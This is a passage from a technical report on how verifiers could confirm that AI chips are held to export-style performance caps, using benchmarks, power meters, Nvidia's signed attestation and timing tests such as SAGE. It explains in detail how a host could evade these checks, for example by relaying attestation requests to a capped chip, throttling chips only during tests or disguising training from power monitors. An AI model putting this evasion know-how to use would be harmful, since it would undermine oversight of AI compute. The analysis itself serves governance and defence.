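A verifier can move the chip into its own server and load its own copy of the driver, leaving behind any settings and software on the host's server. But if the manufacturer has built a slowdown into the driver, the verifier's copy will contain it too. An independently written driver would avoid this, but the firmware inside the chip would remain, and Monfared and colleagues note that current firmware is closed and signed by the manufacturer. The verifier still has to assume that the firmware treats its server and benchmark like any others. That assumption is fair if the host is an ordinary customer of an honest manufacturer, but poor if the manufacturer belongs to the host's own country.

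A tester who controls power and cooling can rule out heat and a weak power supply as causes of a slow result. If the chip still runs slowly with ample electricity and cold water, the cause could be the cap or deliberate throttling applied only during the test. The tester can't tell which from a low power draw, because a real cap can also keep a chip far below its power limit, as it did on the CMP 170HX mining card.

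Unannounced tests defend against a host that prepares for inspections by hand. Baker and colleagues suggest taking measurements either at random times or so often that lowering performance just before each one would be impractical. However, software can change a chip's settings before an inspector reaches the rack. Unannounced tests also don't help against a driver or firmware that recognises the test when it starts and slows the chip then.

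### Tests that look like ordinary work

If neither the host nor its software can tell a test from real work, the host has to run everything slowly or risk being caught, even if the cap itself is missing. The tests don't have to be perfectly disguised. If the host's software fails to recognise one test in twenty, and the chip runs at full speed each time, sixty independent tests would expose the chip about 95% of the time.

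UL's private app shows that a disguised test can work, but the phones UL tested recognised a public app by its name. Huawei's firmware also slowed all 3D work by default and exempted the programs on a list. A host that wanted its chips to look slow could likewise leave them slow by default and allow full speed only for its own jobs. A new test would then run slowly because it was not on the list, so the host would not need to recognise it and a better disguise would not help.

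To counter a default of this kind, the verifier has to time work that the host itself wants to finish quickly. It could pick a random job from the host's queue and have it rerun under observation with the same code and data. This works only if the host can't swap the job or change the chip's settings before the rerun. The rerun also exposes the host's models and code unless the two sides have a computer that both trust to keep them secret.

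### Comparing the test with the host's real jobs

A host benefits from running its own jobs fast, so their speed is harder to fake than a benchmark score. The average rate per chip is the number of operations in the job divided by the number of chips and by the time taken. On a thousand chips capped at the H20's rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations should take at least 78 days, as calculated earlier. If the run took 30 days, each chip averaged 386 trillion operations a second, more than two and a half times its supposed peak, so the cap can't be in place.

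As with a benchmark, a fast job proves that a cap is missing, but a slow job may just be inefficient. Baker and colleagues put the utilisation of AI chips, the share of their peak performance that they achieve, at anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. An uncapped H200 at 10% utilisation would do 99 trillion operations a second, well within the H20's peak. While the chip runs at that rate, the host gains no extra arithmetic performance from the missing cap, but could raise the rate at any time.

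The comparison also depends on the host's records. A host could report fewer operations than a job contained, or leave the job out. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes how operators can estimate the utilisation of every job without looking at its code, by combining a counter of matrix-unit activity with the clock speed. That would be convenient for a verifier, but both readings come from the chip through the host's software. Gargiulo and Kulp warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that an operator could invent such readings or replay old ones from an approved job.

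A missing cap can also undermine proposals for monitoring what chips do. In the "compute accounting" that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier works out how many chip-hours the declared jobs should have needed and checks that few hours are left over for secret work. One version divides the declared operations by the chip's theoretical peak and an assumed utilisation. If the verifier uses the H20's peak but the chips are really uncapped H200s, a job that seems to fill a month needs only 15% of it at the same utilisation, leaving 85% for undeclared work that the check would miss. Baker and colleagues recognise that a manufacturer might misstate the peak, and suggest comparing the chips with known reference chips or scanning the silicon layer by layer.

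### What a power meter can add

Arithmetic uses electricity, and a verifier can measure electricity with its own meter on the supply cable, where the host's software has no influence. The basic relation is:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead includes leakage in the silicon, idle circuits and, if the meter is further from the chip, fans and power supplies.

The most useful comparison is between the chip's highest power draw in the tests and its highest in daily operation. If a chip draws 300 watts in the hardest test the verifier can devise and 600 watts the next day, the test didn't bring out everything the chip could do. For example, Techgage's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580* reports that a whole computer with this card drew 319 watts during the OCCT stress test and 418 watts during a less strenuous graphics benchmark. The stress test should have used more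 power, so the lower figure showed that the card was being throttled, even though the driver reported full speed.

A correctly capped accelerator could show a similar gap if the cap slows only the matrix units, because work that keeps the memory and links busy may use more power than a matrix benchmark. The verifier should therefore also measure power during tests of memory, links and ordinary cores, and during a test that uses several of them together. It should compare short intervals rather than monthly totals, because a chip that runs at full speed for half the day and then sits idle can use about as much energy as one that runs at half speed all day.

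A host could respond by making a throttled chip waste power during tests, so that it drew as much as in daily operation. The chip would then use too much energy per operation, which the verifier could detect by comparing it with chips of the same model that it knows are correctly capped. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy figures for several A100s under the same conditions agreed to within 2 to 3%, so a large discrepancy would stand out.

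### Why power does not give the speed

A chip's speed is much harder to calculate from its power when the host chooses the work. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured energy use from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, for 8-bit matrices of zeros, to 19.5 picojoules, for 32-bit numbers chosen to use a lot of energy. Even 16-bit multiplications used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. A chip that spent 220 watts on 16-bit arithmetic could therefore be doing anything from 100 to 200 trillion operations a second. A cap of 148 trillion is near the middle of that range.

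Idle power adds to the uncertainty. The same A100 drew 62.9 watts when cold and unused but 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Those extra 33 watts could power about 65 trillion of the least energy-intensive 8-bit operations a second. Inefficient jobs also add uncertainty, since a chip waiting for its memory or for other chips uses electricity while doing little arithmetic. When several jobs share a chip or a meter, the verifier sees only their combined power use.

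Kimpson and colleagues used these measurements to calculate how much undeclared computation a verifier could fail to rule out from power readings. They expressed it as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. If the verifier knows only the power and the number format, their upper bound is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because hidden 8-bit work runs up to twice as fast as declared 16-bit work. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, so they also ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one with hidden work and one without. The hidden work took up between 0.19 and 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

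Even the lower of those figures is serious for a cap at the H20's level, which is 15% of full speed. Declared work that took up 10% of the A100 made it possible to hide work that took up another 19%. A chip whose cap is missing could therefore perform well over its permitted number of operations while using no more energy than an honestly declared job might.

The bound falls to 0.34 if the verifier reruns the declared work on its own hardware and measures how much energy it uses. But this requires knowing the clock speed and voltage at which the host ran the work, and no method of checking these from outside is ready for use. Without such a method, the bound stays at about 1. The bound reaches 0.059 only if the verifier also assumes that the hidden work resembles two language-model jobs that Kimpson and colleagues measured, and that the chip was never in its coldest idle state. They took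 their readings from the A100's own energy counter, and a meter on the cable would add uncertainty from losses in the power supply.

### Experiments on identifying work from its power draw

Power readings have done better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of an H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computation. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. They then disguised training in four ways, each of which slowed it by 28 to 69%. The software still detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of the one being tested. It detected the fourth, which mixed small updates to the model with a lot of inference, 48 to 88% of the time. Adding an extra rule raised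 that to at least 98%.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that an H200 drew during approved work and flagged any current that looked different, so the method needed no examples of forbidden work. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The experiment used one chip and one small model.

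These detectors ignore how much current the chip draws and look only at the pattern, so neither can tell a verifier whether a chip is above its cap. A verifier might adapt Kimpson's approach by recording a correctly capped chip at work and watching for changes, because removing the cap would alter the timing of the same job. Nobody has tried this on a downgraded chip. The adapted version would also have the main weakness of Kimpson's method. When he added a small amount of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a fault. Likewise, if the cap was already missing when the verifier made its recordings, full speed would count as normal.

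Scher and Thiergart expect that a state's workloads would be difficult to classify from power draw alone, though easier if inspectors had temporary access to the code. A state would have the resources to design disguises that defeat a particular detector, and neither H200 experiment tested disguises of that kind.

A power meter on a whole data centre can detect AI training because the chips calculate together and then exchange their results, which makes total power rise and fall about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found this pattern in at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They used simulated power data, and other work that repeats at a similar pace would also set off their detector.

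A verifier could use the rhythm to measure how fast a capped chip runs a real job, without relying on the host's clocks or counters. Suppose each training step takes 10¹⁷ operations on a thousand chips. At one step a second, each chip averages 100 trillion operations a second. At two steps a second, it would average 200 trillion, which is more than the H20's peak. The verifier would have to confirm how many operations a step takes, perhaps by rerunning one on a trusted machine. A host could obscure the rhythm by varying the work in each step, but when Kimpson and colleagues trained a small model this way, it needed 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same quality.

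## What does a signed firmware report prove about a chip's limits?

Benchmarks and power meters measure a chip from outside, so they can't show why it is slow. Attestation gives a verifier evidence from inside the chip. If the verifier knew exactly which firmware the chip had loaded, and knew that this firmware enforced a cap and didn't behave differently during tests, a slow test result would be much better evidence that the chip is slow.

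Nvidia designed its attestation for cloud computing. A customer who rents a chip and sends it private data wants proof that the chip is genuine and that the cloud operator has not tampered with its firmware. The customer trusts Nvidia but not the operator, just as a verifier might trust the manufacturer but not the host.

### How the chip makes and signs the report

Most of the firmware involved is closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM and Ohio State University, pieced the procedure together from Nvidia's patents, its open driver code and messages intercepted on an H100.

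The procedure relies on digital signatures. A signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or company.

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into fuses on each chip's die and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only a security processor inside the chip can read the secret key. Every report the chip later signs depends on this key and on Nvidia's own signing keys, which together form the root of trust.

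The chip starts through secure boot, in which each piece of code checks the next one before running it. The first piece sits in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. It checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware of a small security processor, and on some boards a separate chip also checks this signature. The driver on the server then supplies the firmware for the processor that manages the rest of the chip, and the security processor runs that firmware only if Nvidia's signature on it is valid.

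The chip also derives a new pair of keys for signing reports, by combining its fused secret with hashes of particular pieces of firmware:

attestation key = f(fused secret, firmware hashes)

Any change to the firmware changes its hash completely, so a chip that starts with different firmware in those places gets a different key, which does not match the old certificate. An earlier paper, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), adds that certain security fuses are also inputs to the calculation.

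The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the chip includes it in the report before signing. Without the nonce, a host could save a report signed while the chip ran approved firmware and present it after changing the firmware.

The report contains 64 numbered records and a block of data that identifies the firmware and driver versions. The records are the attested values, and the most important are hashes of firmware and settings. To check the signature, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates. The fused key signs the attestation key's certificate, Nvidia signs the fused key's certificate, and the remaining certificates lead up to Nvidia's root certificate. Three of the five come from the driver on the host's server, so the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy. Otherwise, a dishonest host could supply an entirely false chain. The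 verifier also checks with an online Nvidia service whether any of the certificates have been revoked, which Nvidia might do after learning that somebody had extracted a key.

Finally, the verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for the firmware and driver versions named in the report. These come in signed files with their own certificates. If an attested value is not among those the files allow, the chip fails the check.

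In a cloud, the checking software normally runs on the operator's server, inside a protected virtual machine that the operator should be unable to read or alter. An inspector can avoid relying on that protection by doing all the checks on a separate computer. The nonce and the report can still travel over the host's network, because any change to the report on the way would invalidate its signature.

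### What the report covers

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every field that the company's checking software outputs after reading a chip's report. The fields include the hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver version and the version of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. They also include the status of each certificate, whether the nonce matched, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging facilities are enabled. Another field shows whether the attested values matched the reference values, and an optional one identifies the chip's connections to NVLink switches. The list has no field for clock speed, active cores, memory bandwidth or link speed.

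Some of this information could still affect the comparison, because the 64 records cover more than the software describes. But Nvidia's reference files give the records only generic numbered names, and developers have asked on the company's forum what the numbers stand for.

According to an advisory about faulty memory, Nvidia permanently switches off defective memory channels on some Hopper chips by blowing fuses, so that customers can keep using the chips. This changes the attested values, and chips repaired this way failed attestation with several older driver versions. At least some fuse settings therefore affect the report, so a cap that switched off memory channels by blowing fuses might affect it too.

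Nvidia fixed this with a newer driver version that handles repaired chips correctly, presumably because its reference values allow for the repair. If so, two chips with different numbers of working memory channels can both pass, and a result of "success" doesn't distinguish them. The verifier should therefore ask for the attested values themselves and compare them with those from a chip it knows is correctly capped. A difference would show that the two chips differ in some way, but not how, because a hash can't be turned back into the setting that produced it. The verifier could only guess possible settings and hash each one, and it would need to know the exact format to do that.

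The driver record also covers less than its name suggests. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a developer reports that attestation still succeeded after they loaded a modified driver. A reply explains that the signed values cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the chip, but not the driver program that runs on the server. If a cap existed only in that program, a host could remove it by installing a different driver and still pass attestation.

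Nvidia documents its network cards better. Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Manifest* gives this list for the ConnectX-7, a card that connects servers to one another:

| Record | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version of the list of records | Readable number, 4 bytes |
| 2 | Boot level 1 firmware | Hash, 64 bytes |
| 3 | Boot level 2 firmware | Hash, 64 bytes |
| 4 | Boot level 3 firmware | Hash, 64 bytes |
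| 5 | Boot level 4 firmware | Hash, 64 bytes |

A verifier can tell at once what each record means, but none of the records gives the speed of the card's network port, since Nvidia includes only entries that affect the device's security. Some proposals would leave chips at full speed and limit the traffic between groups of them. If such a limit were an adjustable setting on a network card, a verifier could not tell from these reference values whether it was on. If Nvidia built the limit into special firmware for the card, that firmware would have a different hash, and a verifier could use the report to confirm that the card had loaded it.

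### Why approved firmware does not prove that a cap is in force

If every check succeeds, the verifier knows that a genuine Nvidia chip has loaded firmware that Nvidia approves. To conclude that the chip is capped, the verifier also has to know that this firmware enforces the cap on this particular chip, and that the host can't lift the cap while the firmware is running. The signed report gives no direct evidence of either.

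Fast and slow products may use the same firmware. The driver reference files in Nvidia's advisory are labeled GH100, the name of the Hopper die. The H100 and the H200 share that die, so the driver probably loads the same firmware on both. If so, matching that firmware to the reference file would not distinguish a capped Hopper chip from an uncapped one, and only the VBIOS or the fuses could.

Approved firmware also accepts ordinary commands to change the chip's speed. The profiling tool mentioned earlier nearly halved a Blackwell chip's clock speed without installing new firmware, and no claim on Nvidia's list would show the change. A host that throttled a chip only for an inspection could therefore present a true report during the inspection and afterwards.

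A cap might also depend on a register, a small storage location that controls part of the chip. A server administrator can normally read and change many of these registers. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the operator, blocks access to most of them. Gu and colleagues read all of the roughly 4.2 million four-byte register locations that an H100 exposes to its server. With the mode off, 7.94% of them returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 did, or about 0.02%. Nvidia has not published what those locations do, so an outsider can't rule out that one of them affects speed. The experiment tested only reading, but a verifier would need to know which registers the server can change.

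This protection works only while the mode is on. The host can change the mode setting, and the change takes effect at the chip's next reset. A verifier relying on blocked registers to keep a cap in place would therefore also need the report to show that the mode is on.

### What a useful report would contain

To show that a cap is in force, a report would have to state the chip's limits in a form the verifier can read. The table lists the necessary entries and what Nvidia's documents currently show for each.

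| Entry | What it should state | What Nvidia reports now |
|---|---|---|
| Clock ceilings | The highest core and memory clocks that the chip will accept | Nothing |
| Enabled units | The number of working cores and matrix units, and any limits on particular instructions or number formats | Nothing readable, although fuses affect the attested values |
| Memory | Working channels, capacity and highest data rate | Nothing readable, although switching off a channel by fuse changes the attested values |
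| Links | The number of working links and the highest speed of each | Optional identifiers for connections to switches |
| Debug state | Whether engineers' tools can control the chip directly | Enabled or disabled |
| Control of changes | Whether each limit is in a fuse, in firmware or in a setting, and who can change it | Whether secure boot is on |

The clock entry has to give the maximum speed, because the current speed shows only how fast the chip is running at that moment. The report needs an entry on instructions because a manufacturer can slow down one instruction and leave others alone, as Nvidia did on the CMP 170HX mining card. Debug state matters because debugging tools may be able to override the firmware's limits.

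With these entries, the verifier could calculate a peak rate like the one on a datasheet, but using the enabled units and the highest permitted clock. This rate would be an upper limit, which a benchmark can't provide. For example, an imaginary chip with 100 matrix units that each do 4,000 operations per cycle could do 600 trillion operations a second with a clock ceiling of 1.5 gigahertz, or 148 trillion, the same as the H20, with a ceiling of 0.37 gigahertz. The verifier could then run a benchmark to check the report. If the reported limit was 148 trillion, a higher result would prove that the report was false. A result of about 104 trillion, or 70% of the limit, would be consistent with a correctly capped chip. A host that slowed down an uncapped chip for the test would also have to falsify the signed report.

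The report format could include a clock ceiling or a count of working cores as a readable value, like the version number already in the network-card table. The underlying standard uses that type of value for firmware configuration. The manufacturer would have to define the entries, publish their meaning and make sure the chip fills them in correctly.

If ordinary firmware writes the clock ceiling into a signed report, that entry is only as trustworthy as the firmware. It would be better for code in read-only memory, or a separate circuit, to read the fuses and limits directly. Even then, the report would describe the chip only at one moment, so each limit would also need a lock that prevented later changes.

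The chip could instead keep a signed record of the highest rate it had reached since the last inspection. A host that slowed the chip down for an inspection and ran it at full speed afterwards would then leave evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and link traffic. Ansari considers repurposed counters the weakest of three proposed designs against a hostile operator, because the manufacturer meant them for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. A record of past speed would also miss a chip that had lost its cap but had not yet run fast.

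### Forged reports and reports from another chip

A forged report passes the signature check even though no genuine chip in the stated condition signed it, so the firmware versions and settings it lists are false. To produce one, a host would need a private key or a flaw that made the chip sign a false statement. Researchers have found many weaknesses in comparable protections. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 in Intel and AMD products in 2024.

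Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia's design is not meant to stop an attacker who opens the chip's package and probes the connections inside. They consider such an attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A cloud customer can reasonably accept that risk, but a state that owns a hundred thousand chips could sacrifice a number of them to learn how to extract a key.

Each chip has its own key, so one extracted key gives the host only one identity, though the host can sign any number of reports with it. The verifier can limit the damage by keeping a list of the identifiers of all declared chips and rejecting any that appears twice. It can also look for physical signs that someone has opened a chip. Ansari argues that hardware for treaties should aim to make tampering evident to an inspector, because preventing it entirely is too high a standard.

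A relayed report is genuine but comes from the wrong chip. The verifier asks one chip for a report, and the host passes the request to another chip that really is capped. The signature, certificates and reference values are all correct, so the verifier wrongly believes the report came from the chip it asked. Sending a new number (a nonce) with each request doesn't prevent this, because the capped chip signs the number as soon as it arrives.

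Timing would rarely reveal that a request had been passed to the next rack. Ansari describes proposals to locate chips by measuring how long a signed answer takes to arrive. Because no signal can travel faster than light, this can show that a chip is in roughly the right region. But a signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 metres in a microsecond, so sending the request one rack over would add far too little delay to notice.

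The surest way to know that a report came from a particular chip is to move that chip into the verifier's own server and disconnect it from everything else, so that no other chip can produce the report. If the chips stay in their racks, the verifier can request reports from all of them at about the same time and require a different identifier from each. A host with 1,000 declared chips, 50 of them uncapped, would then need another 50 capped chips elsewhere to produce reports in their place. The verifier could make this substitution harder by recording each chip's identifier when it physically inspects the chip and attaching a tamper-evident label with the same number.

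The verifier should also check that the report and the benchmark come from the same chip. In confidential-computing mode, the driver and the chip agree on a shared secret and use it to encrypt the traffic between them. If the verifier ran its own driver and tied this encrypted session to the attestation, it would know that the chip receiving the work was the one that signed the report. This would stop a host from getting the report from a capped chip and the benchmark result from another, but it would not prove which rack the chip was in.

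Even with secure boot, a valid signature does not show that genuine firmware is free of flaws that a host could exploit (Gu et al., 2025).

### What the manufacturer could sign

Nvidia signs the firmware, certifies the keys, publishes the reference values and reports which certificates have been revoked. A verifier that accepts an attestation therefore trusts Nvidia at every stage. That trust is reasonable for a US export official checking Nvidia chips, because the company is subject to US law and would lose a lot if it were caught lying.

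A signed report doesn't prove that a chip is capped if the manufacturer is on the host's side. Suppose China wants to verify a cap on chips in American data centres. The US government could ask or order Nvidia to sign special firmware that runs at full speed, and to publish its hash as the reference value for the capped version. The chips would accept the firmware, the report's signature would be valid, and the attested values would match, because each step checks only that Nvidia has approved something. A manufacturer that had kept copies of the fused keys could also produce reports without using the chips.

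Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips, so its chips may eventually offer signed reports too. An American verifier could trust those reports only as much as it trusts Huawei.

The host may also distrust the manufacturer. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained backdoors, hidden functions that would let an outsider track the chip or switch it off. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody a way to control them remotely. It also argued publicly against building in "kill switches", saying they would create a weakness that attackers could exploit.

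Nvidia's denial may well be true, but outsiders can't confirm it while most of the firmware remains closed. A Chinese host would have similar doubts about any new firmware that Nvidia supplied to enforce or report a cap. It might also object to the revocation check, because each request goes to a server run by an American company and could reveal which chips were under inspection. The parties could reduce their dependence on that company by agreeing on fixed copies of the reference files and certificates, and updating the list of revoked keys together.

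Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to revoke the manufacturer's key, so that the chip runs only firmware the verifier has signed. This would stop the manufacturer from secretly introducing a special version, but it would give the verifier great power over the host's chips. Requiring both sides to sign would be fairer, since neither could introduce firmware alone. Chips already in use may not allow such a change, because the first code they run is in read-only memory and may accept only Nvidia's signature.

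The two sides could also produce the reference values themselves. In Baker and colleagues' version, the two sides would simulate a start-up with the agreed firmware on a protected computer and record the resulting hashes, without the host revealing its private code. They would then use these values, which both had seen being made, instead of the manufacturer's published ones. Someone would still have to study the firmware to confirm that it enforces the cap and has no hidden way around it.

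Even correct reference values do not help if the chip misreports what it has loaded. Baker and colleagues point out that firmware effectively attests to itself, so malicious code that runs early enough could report the hash of something harmless. To find such code, the verifier might have to take some chips apart, destroying them, and scan the memory that holds the first code to run. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, but the verifier could speed up the work by grinding different chips down to different layers, scanning them at the same time, and searching only the security circuits.

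Open designs would make this work easier. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for a root of trust, so engineers from any country can study them for mistakes and hidden functions. Ansari describes a proposal to use one of them in a separate processor that would sit in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and check what the chip does. A Chinese and an American laboratory could each examine the design before either government relied on it.

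An open design shows only what the circuit should do. The verifier would have to scan samples to confirm that the manufacturer had built it as published, and would also have to confirm that the circuit controls the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy that checks signatures perfectly while something else controls the parts that set the clock. To verify a cap, the verifier would have to trace the connection from the root of trust to the clocks, matrix units, memory and links.

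None of this would help much with the chips already in data centres. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, assuming $30,000 each. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in metering, then another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. He thinks there is a substantial but narrowing gap between today's commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access to the chips.

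### If the signatures themselves become weak

Attestation also depends on the mathematics behind the signatures. Nvidia's *SPDM DSP0274* (2025) lists NIST P-384, a standard elliptic curve, for the signatures on its network cards, and the company's GPUs use elliptic-curve signatures too. In this kind of cryptography, the private key is a large number d. The public key is a point Q on the curve, which the signer obtains by adding a fixed point G to itself d times:

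Q = dG

Calculating the public key Q from the private key d is quick, but the signature is secure only as long as nobody can calculate d from Q. A host that could do so would not have to open a chip to get its private key. It could calculate the private key for any chip, or for Nvidia's root certificate, from the public key in the certificate, and sign any report it liked. If the firmware signatures used the same kind of cryptography, the host could also make its chips accept its own firmware.

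This possibility became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, so it is unclear whether the curve Nvidia uses is affected. The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which rely on different mathematics.

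Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, gave a broader warning after receiving a briefing. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes him advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was affected. This advice about preparation doesn't establish that anybody can forge an Nvidia report today, but a verifier negotiating a cap that must last for years should plan for the possibility.

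The US National Security Agency has urged operators of sensitive systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster and to build systems whose algorithms they can change (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). A software update can change the algorithm a website uses, but not the key in an AI chip's fuses or the code in its read-only memory. Ansari notes that when cryptography built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware.

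A firmware update might partly fix the problem for existing chips. While the old signatures are still trustworthy, the update could give each chip an additional post-quantum key, and the verifier could record the matching public key during an inspection. The chip could then sign later reports in a way that the new attacks don't affect. But if the first code to run still checked firmware with the old method, a host that could forge Nvidia's signature might load false firmware and use the new key to sign a false report.

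## Can timing tests replace trust in the manufacturer's keys?

Signed reports depend on keys that the manufacturer controls and that a host might extract or calculate. Software-based attestation needs no keys in the chip. The verifier sends the chip a program that computes a checksum, or short digest, of the program's own code, and accepts the answer only if it is correct and arrives before a time limit. Tampering with the program should make the answer wrong or late. But the verifier has to know the chip's top speed to set the limit, and the two sides may disagree about how fast a downgraded chip can run.

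### How SAGE checks a program by timing it

Researchers built such systems for small embedded devices and for Intel's Pentium 4 processor in 2004 and 2005. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea to Nvidia's A100, apparently the first such system for a GPU. Its verifier is a program in a protected area of the server's main processor. The verifier sends the A100 the checksum program and a random number, called a challenge, for each of the chip's 108 multiprocessors. A multiprocessor is a group of cores with its own matrix units and a small amount of fast memory.

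Each multiprocessor uses its challenge to fill its registers, the storage nearest the cores, with random numbers. It then reads pieces of the program's code in a random order and mixes them into a running total with additions and bit shifts. After 100,000 rounds, the chip combines all the totals and returns one result, which the verifier compares with its own calculation.

The challenge stops an attacker from preparing the answer in advance. The random reading order slows down any attempt to hide altered code, because the attacker's version has to check every read and substitute the original code where necessary. The program also keeps every multiprocessor and register busy, so any extra work has to use memory that takes about 30 clock cycles to reach instead of 4.

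These defences fail if a faster way to compute the checksum exists, since an attacker could use the time saved for tampering. Nvidia publishes very little about the A100's instructions, so Ivanov and colleagues worked out the instruction format and generated the central loop with their own tool. The loop ran about 230% faster than the version Nvidia's assembler produced.

The checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average and used 99% of the chip's peak instruction rate. Over 100 runs, the standard deviation was 0.0009 seconds, and the experimenters set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. They then added one do-nothing instruction to the loop, which already had 428. The fastest run of that version took 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit. A run of the unmodified checksum would exceed the limit about once in 200 attempts, and the verifier would then repeat it.

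That result leaves out one of the planned defences. An attacker could run an altered program while computing the checksum over an intact copy stored elsewhere. To prevent this, the full design has the program rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs. But the A100 loaded the rewritten instructions slowly, and utilisation fell to 75%, which leaves a quarter of the chip's capacity for an attacker to use. Another version reached 100% utilisation, but it ran for 12.4 seconds, and the server's processor needed 8 to 39 minutes to check the answer.

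After a successful check, the verifier and the program on the chip agree on a secret key and use it to protect later jobs. In the final version of their paper, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023) report that this adds less than 5% to the running time of jobs longer than 14.24 milliseconds. They recommend using timing alongside Nvidia's signed reports, because a user who requires both is protected as long as one of them is sound.

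### A restored chip has time to spare

SAGE assumes the verifier knows the chip's model, number of cores, memory design and clock speed. Ivanov and colleagues consider this practical when the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware, and they aim to stop remote attackers who can change only software. They also trust the firmware and assume attackers can't use undocumented features of the chip. These assumptions don't hold for a host trying to evade a cap, because it owns the hardware and may control the firmware.

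Suppose a cap slows every part of an H200 to 15% of its speed, from 989.5 trillion operations a second to 148 trillion, and the checksum takes 148 trillion operations. A correctly capped chip finishes in 1 second. With SAGE's margin of about 0.5%, the time limit is 1.005 seconds. The extra instruction in the SAGE experiment added about 0.7% to the running time, so the table uses that figure for the slowdown from tampering.

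| Chip | Honest program | Tampered program | Result for the tampered program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly capped | 1.000 s | 1.007 s | Too late |
| 1% above the cap | 0.990 s | 0.997 s | Passes |
| 10% above the cap | 0.909 s | 0.915 s | Passes |
| Fully restored | 0.150 s | 0.151 s | Passes |

The fully restored chip could run a program more than six times as long as the honest program and still return a correct answer in time. Even a chip 1% above its cap could fit in two extra instructions. The test is therefore much less strict for a chip that has lost its cap than for one that is still slow.

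A tighter limit doesn't help, because if the verifier set it at about 0.15 seconds to match the uncapped speed, every correctly capped chip would fail. The verifier could reject answers that arrive too early, but a host can delay them. This is a general weakness of the method. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, explains that timing-based schemes assume nobody can speed up the checksum, split it into parallel parts or get help from another device, and that a faster machine breaks them.

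If the verifier had established the chip's top speed another way, such as by inspecting the fuses, timing could confirm that a benchmark program was running unaltered. It still couldn't confirm which firmware the chip had loaded, because SAGE checks only its own program and relies on the firmware being trustworthy.

The choice of instructions matters too. SAGE's checksum runs on the ordinary cores, but the H20's cap seems to apply mainly to the matrix units. The H20's ordinary 32-bit rate is about two thirds of the H100's, so the checksum would probably take about 50% longer on an H20. Restoring the matrix units would not change that time.

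A host could also forward the challenge to another chip, as it could with a request for a signed report. SAGE's margin of 2.3 milliseconds is short enough to detect forwarding to a distant city, where the network delay is longer, but not forwarding from an uncapped chip to a correctly capped one in the next rack.

Timing tests don't remove the manufacturer from the process either. Ivanov and colleagues think chip companies are best placed to design the checksum program, because only they know the architecture in detail. An American verifier that distrusted Huawei's signing keys would have to rely on Huawei's description of its chip instead, or work out the details itself.

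### Four probes for an untrusted chip

Monfared and colleagues study a looser question than the one SAGE addresses, which is whether a verifier can tell that a chip is busy with a given task when neither the chip nor its server is trustworthy. The verifier sends the chip a piece of work, called a probe, and uses the answer and its timing to judge how much of the chip the work occupied. They tried four probes, on an older Nvidia T4 and on an H100.

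| Probe | What mainly limits it | Timing | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Memory and ordinary cores | Varies randomly | T4 |
| Sequential delay function | Ordinary cores | Nearly constant | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Matrix units | Varies randomly | H100 |
| Memory residency | Memory | Depends on where the data is | H100 |

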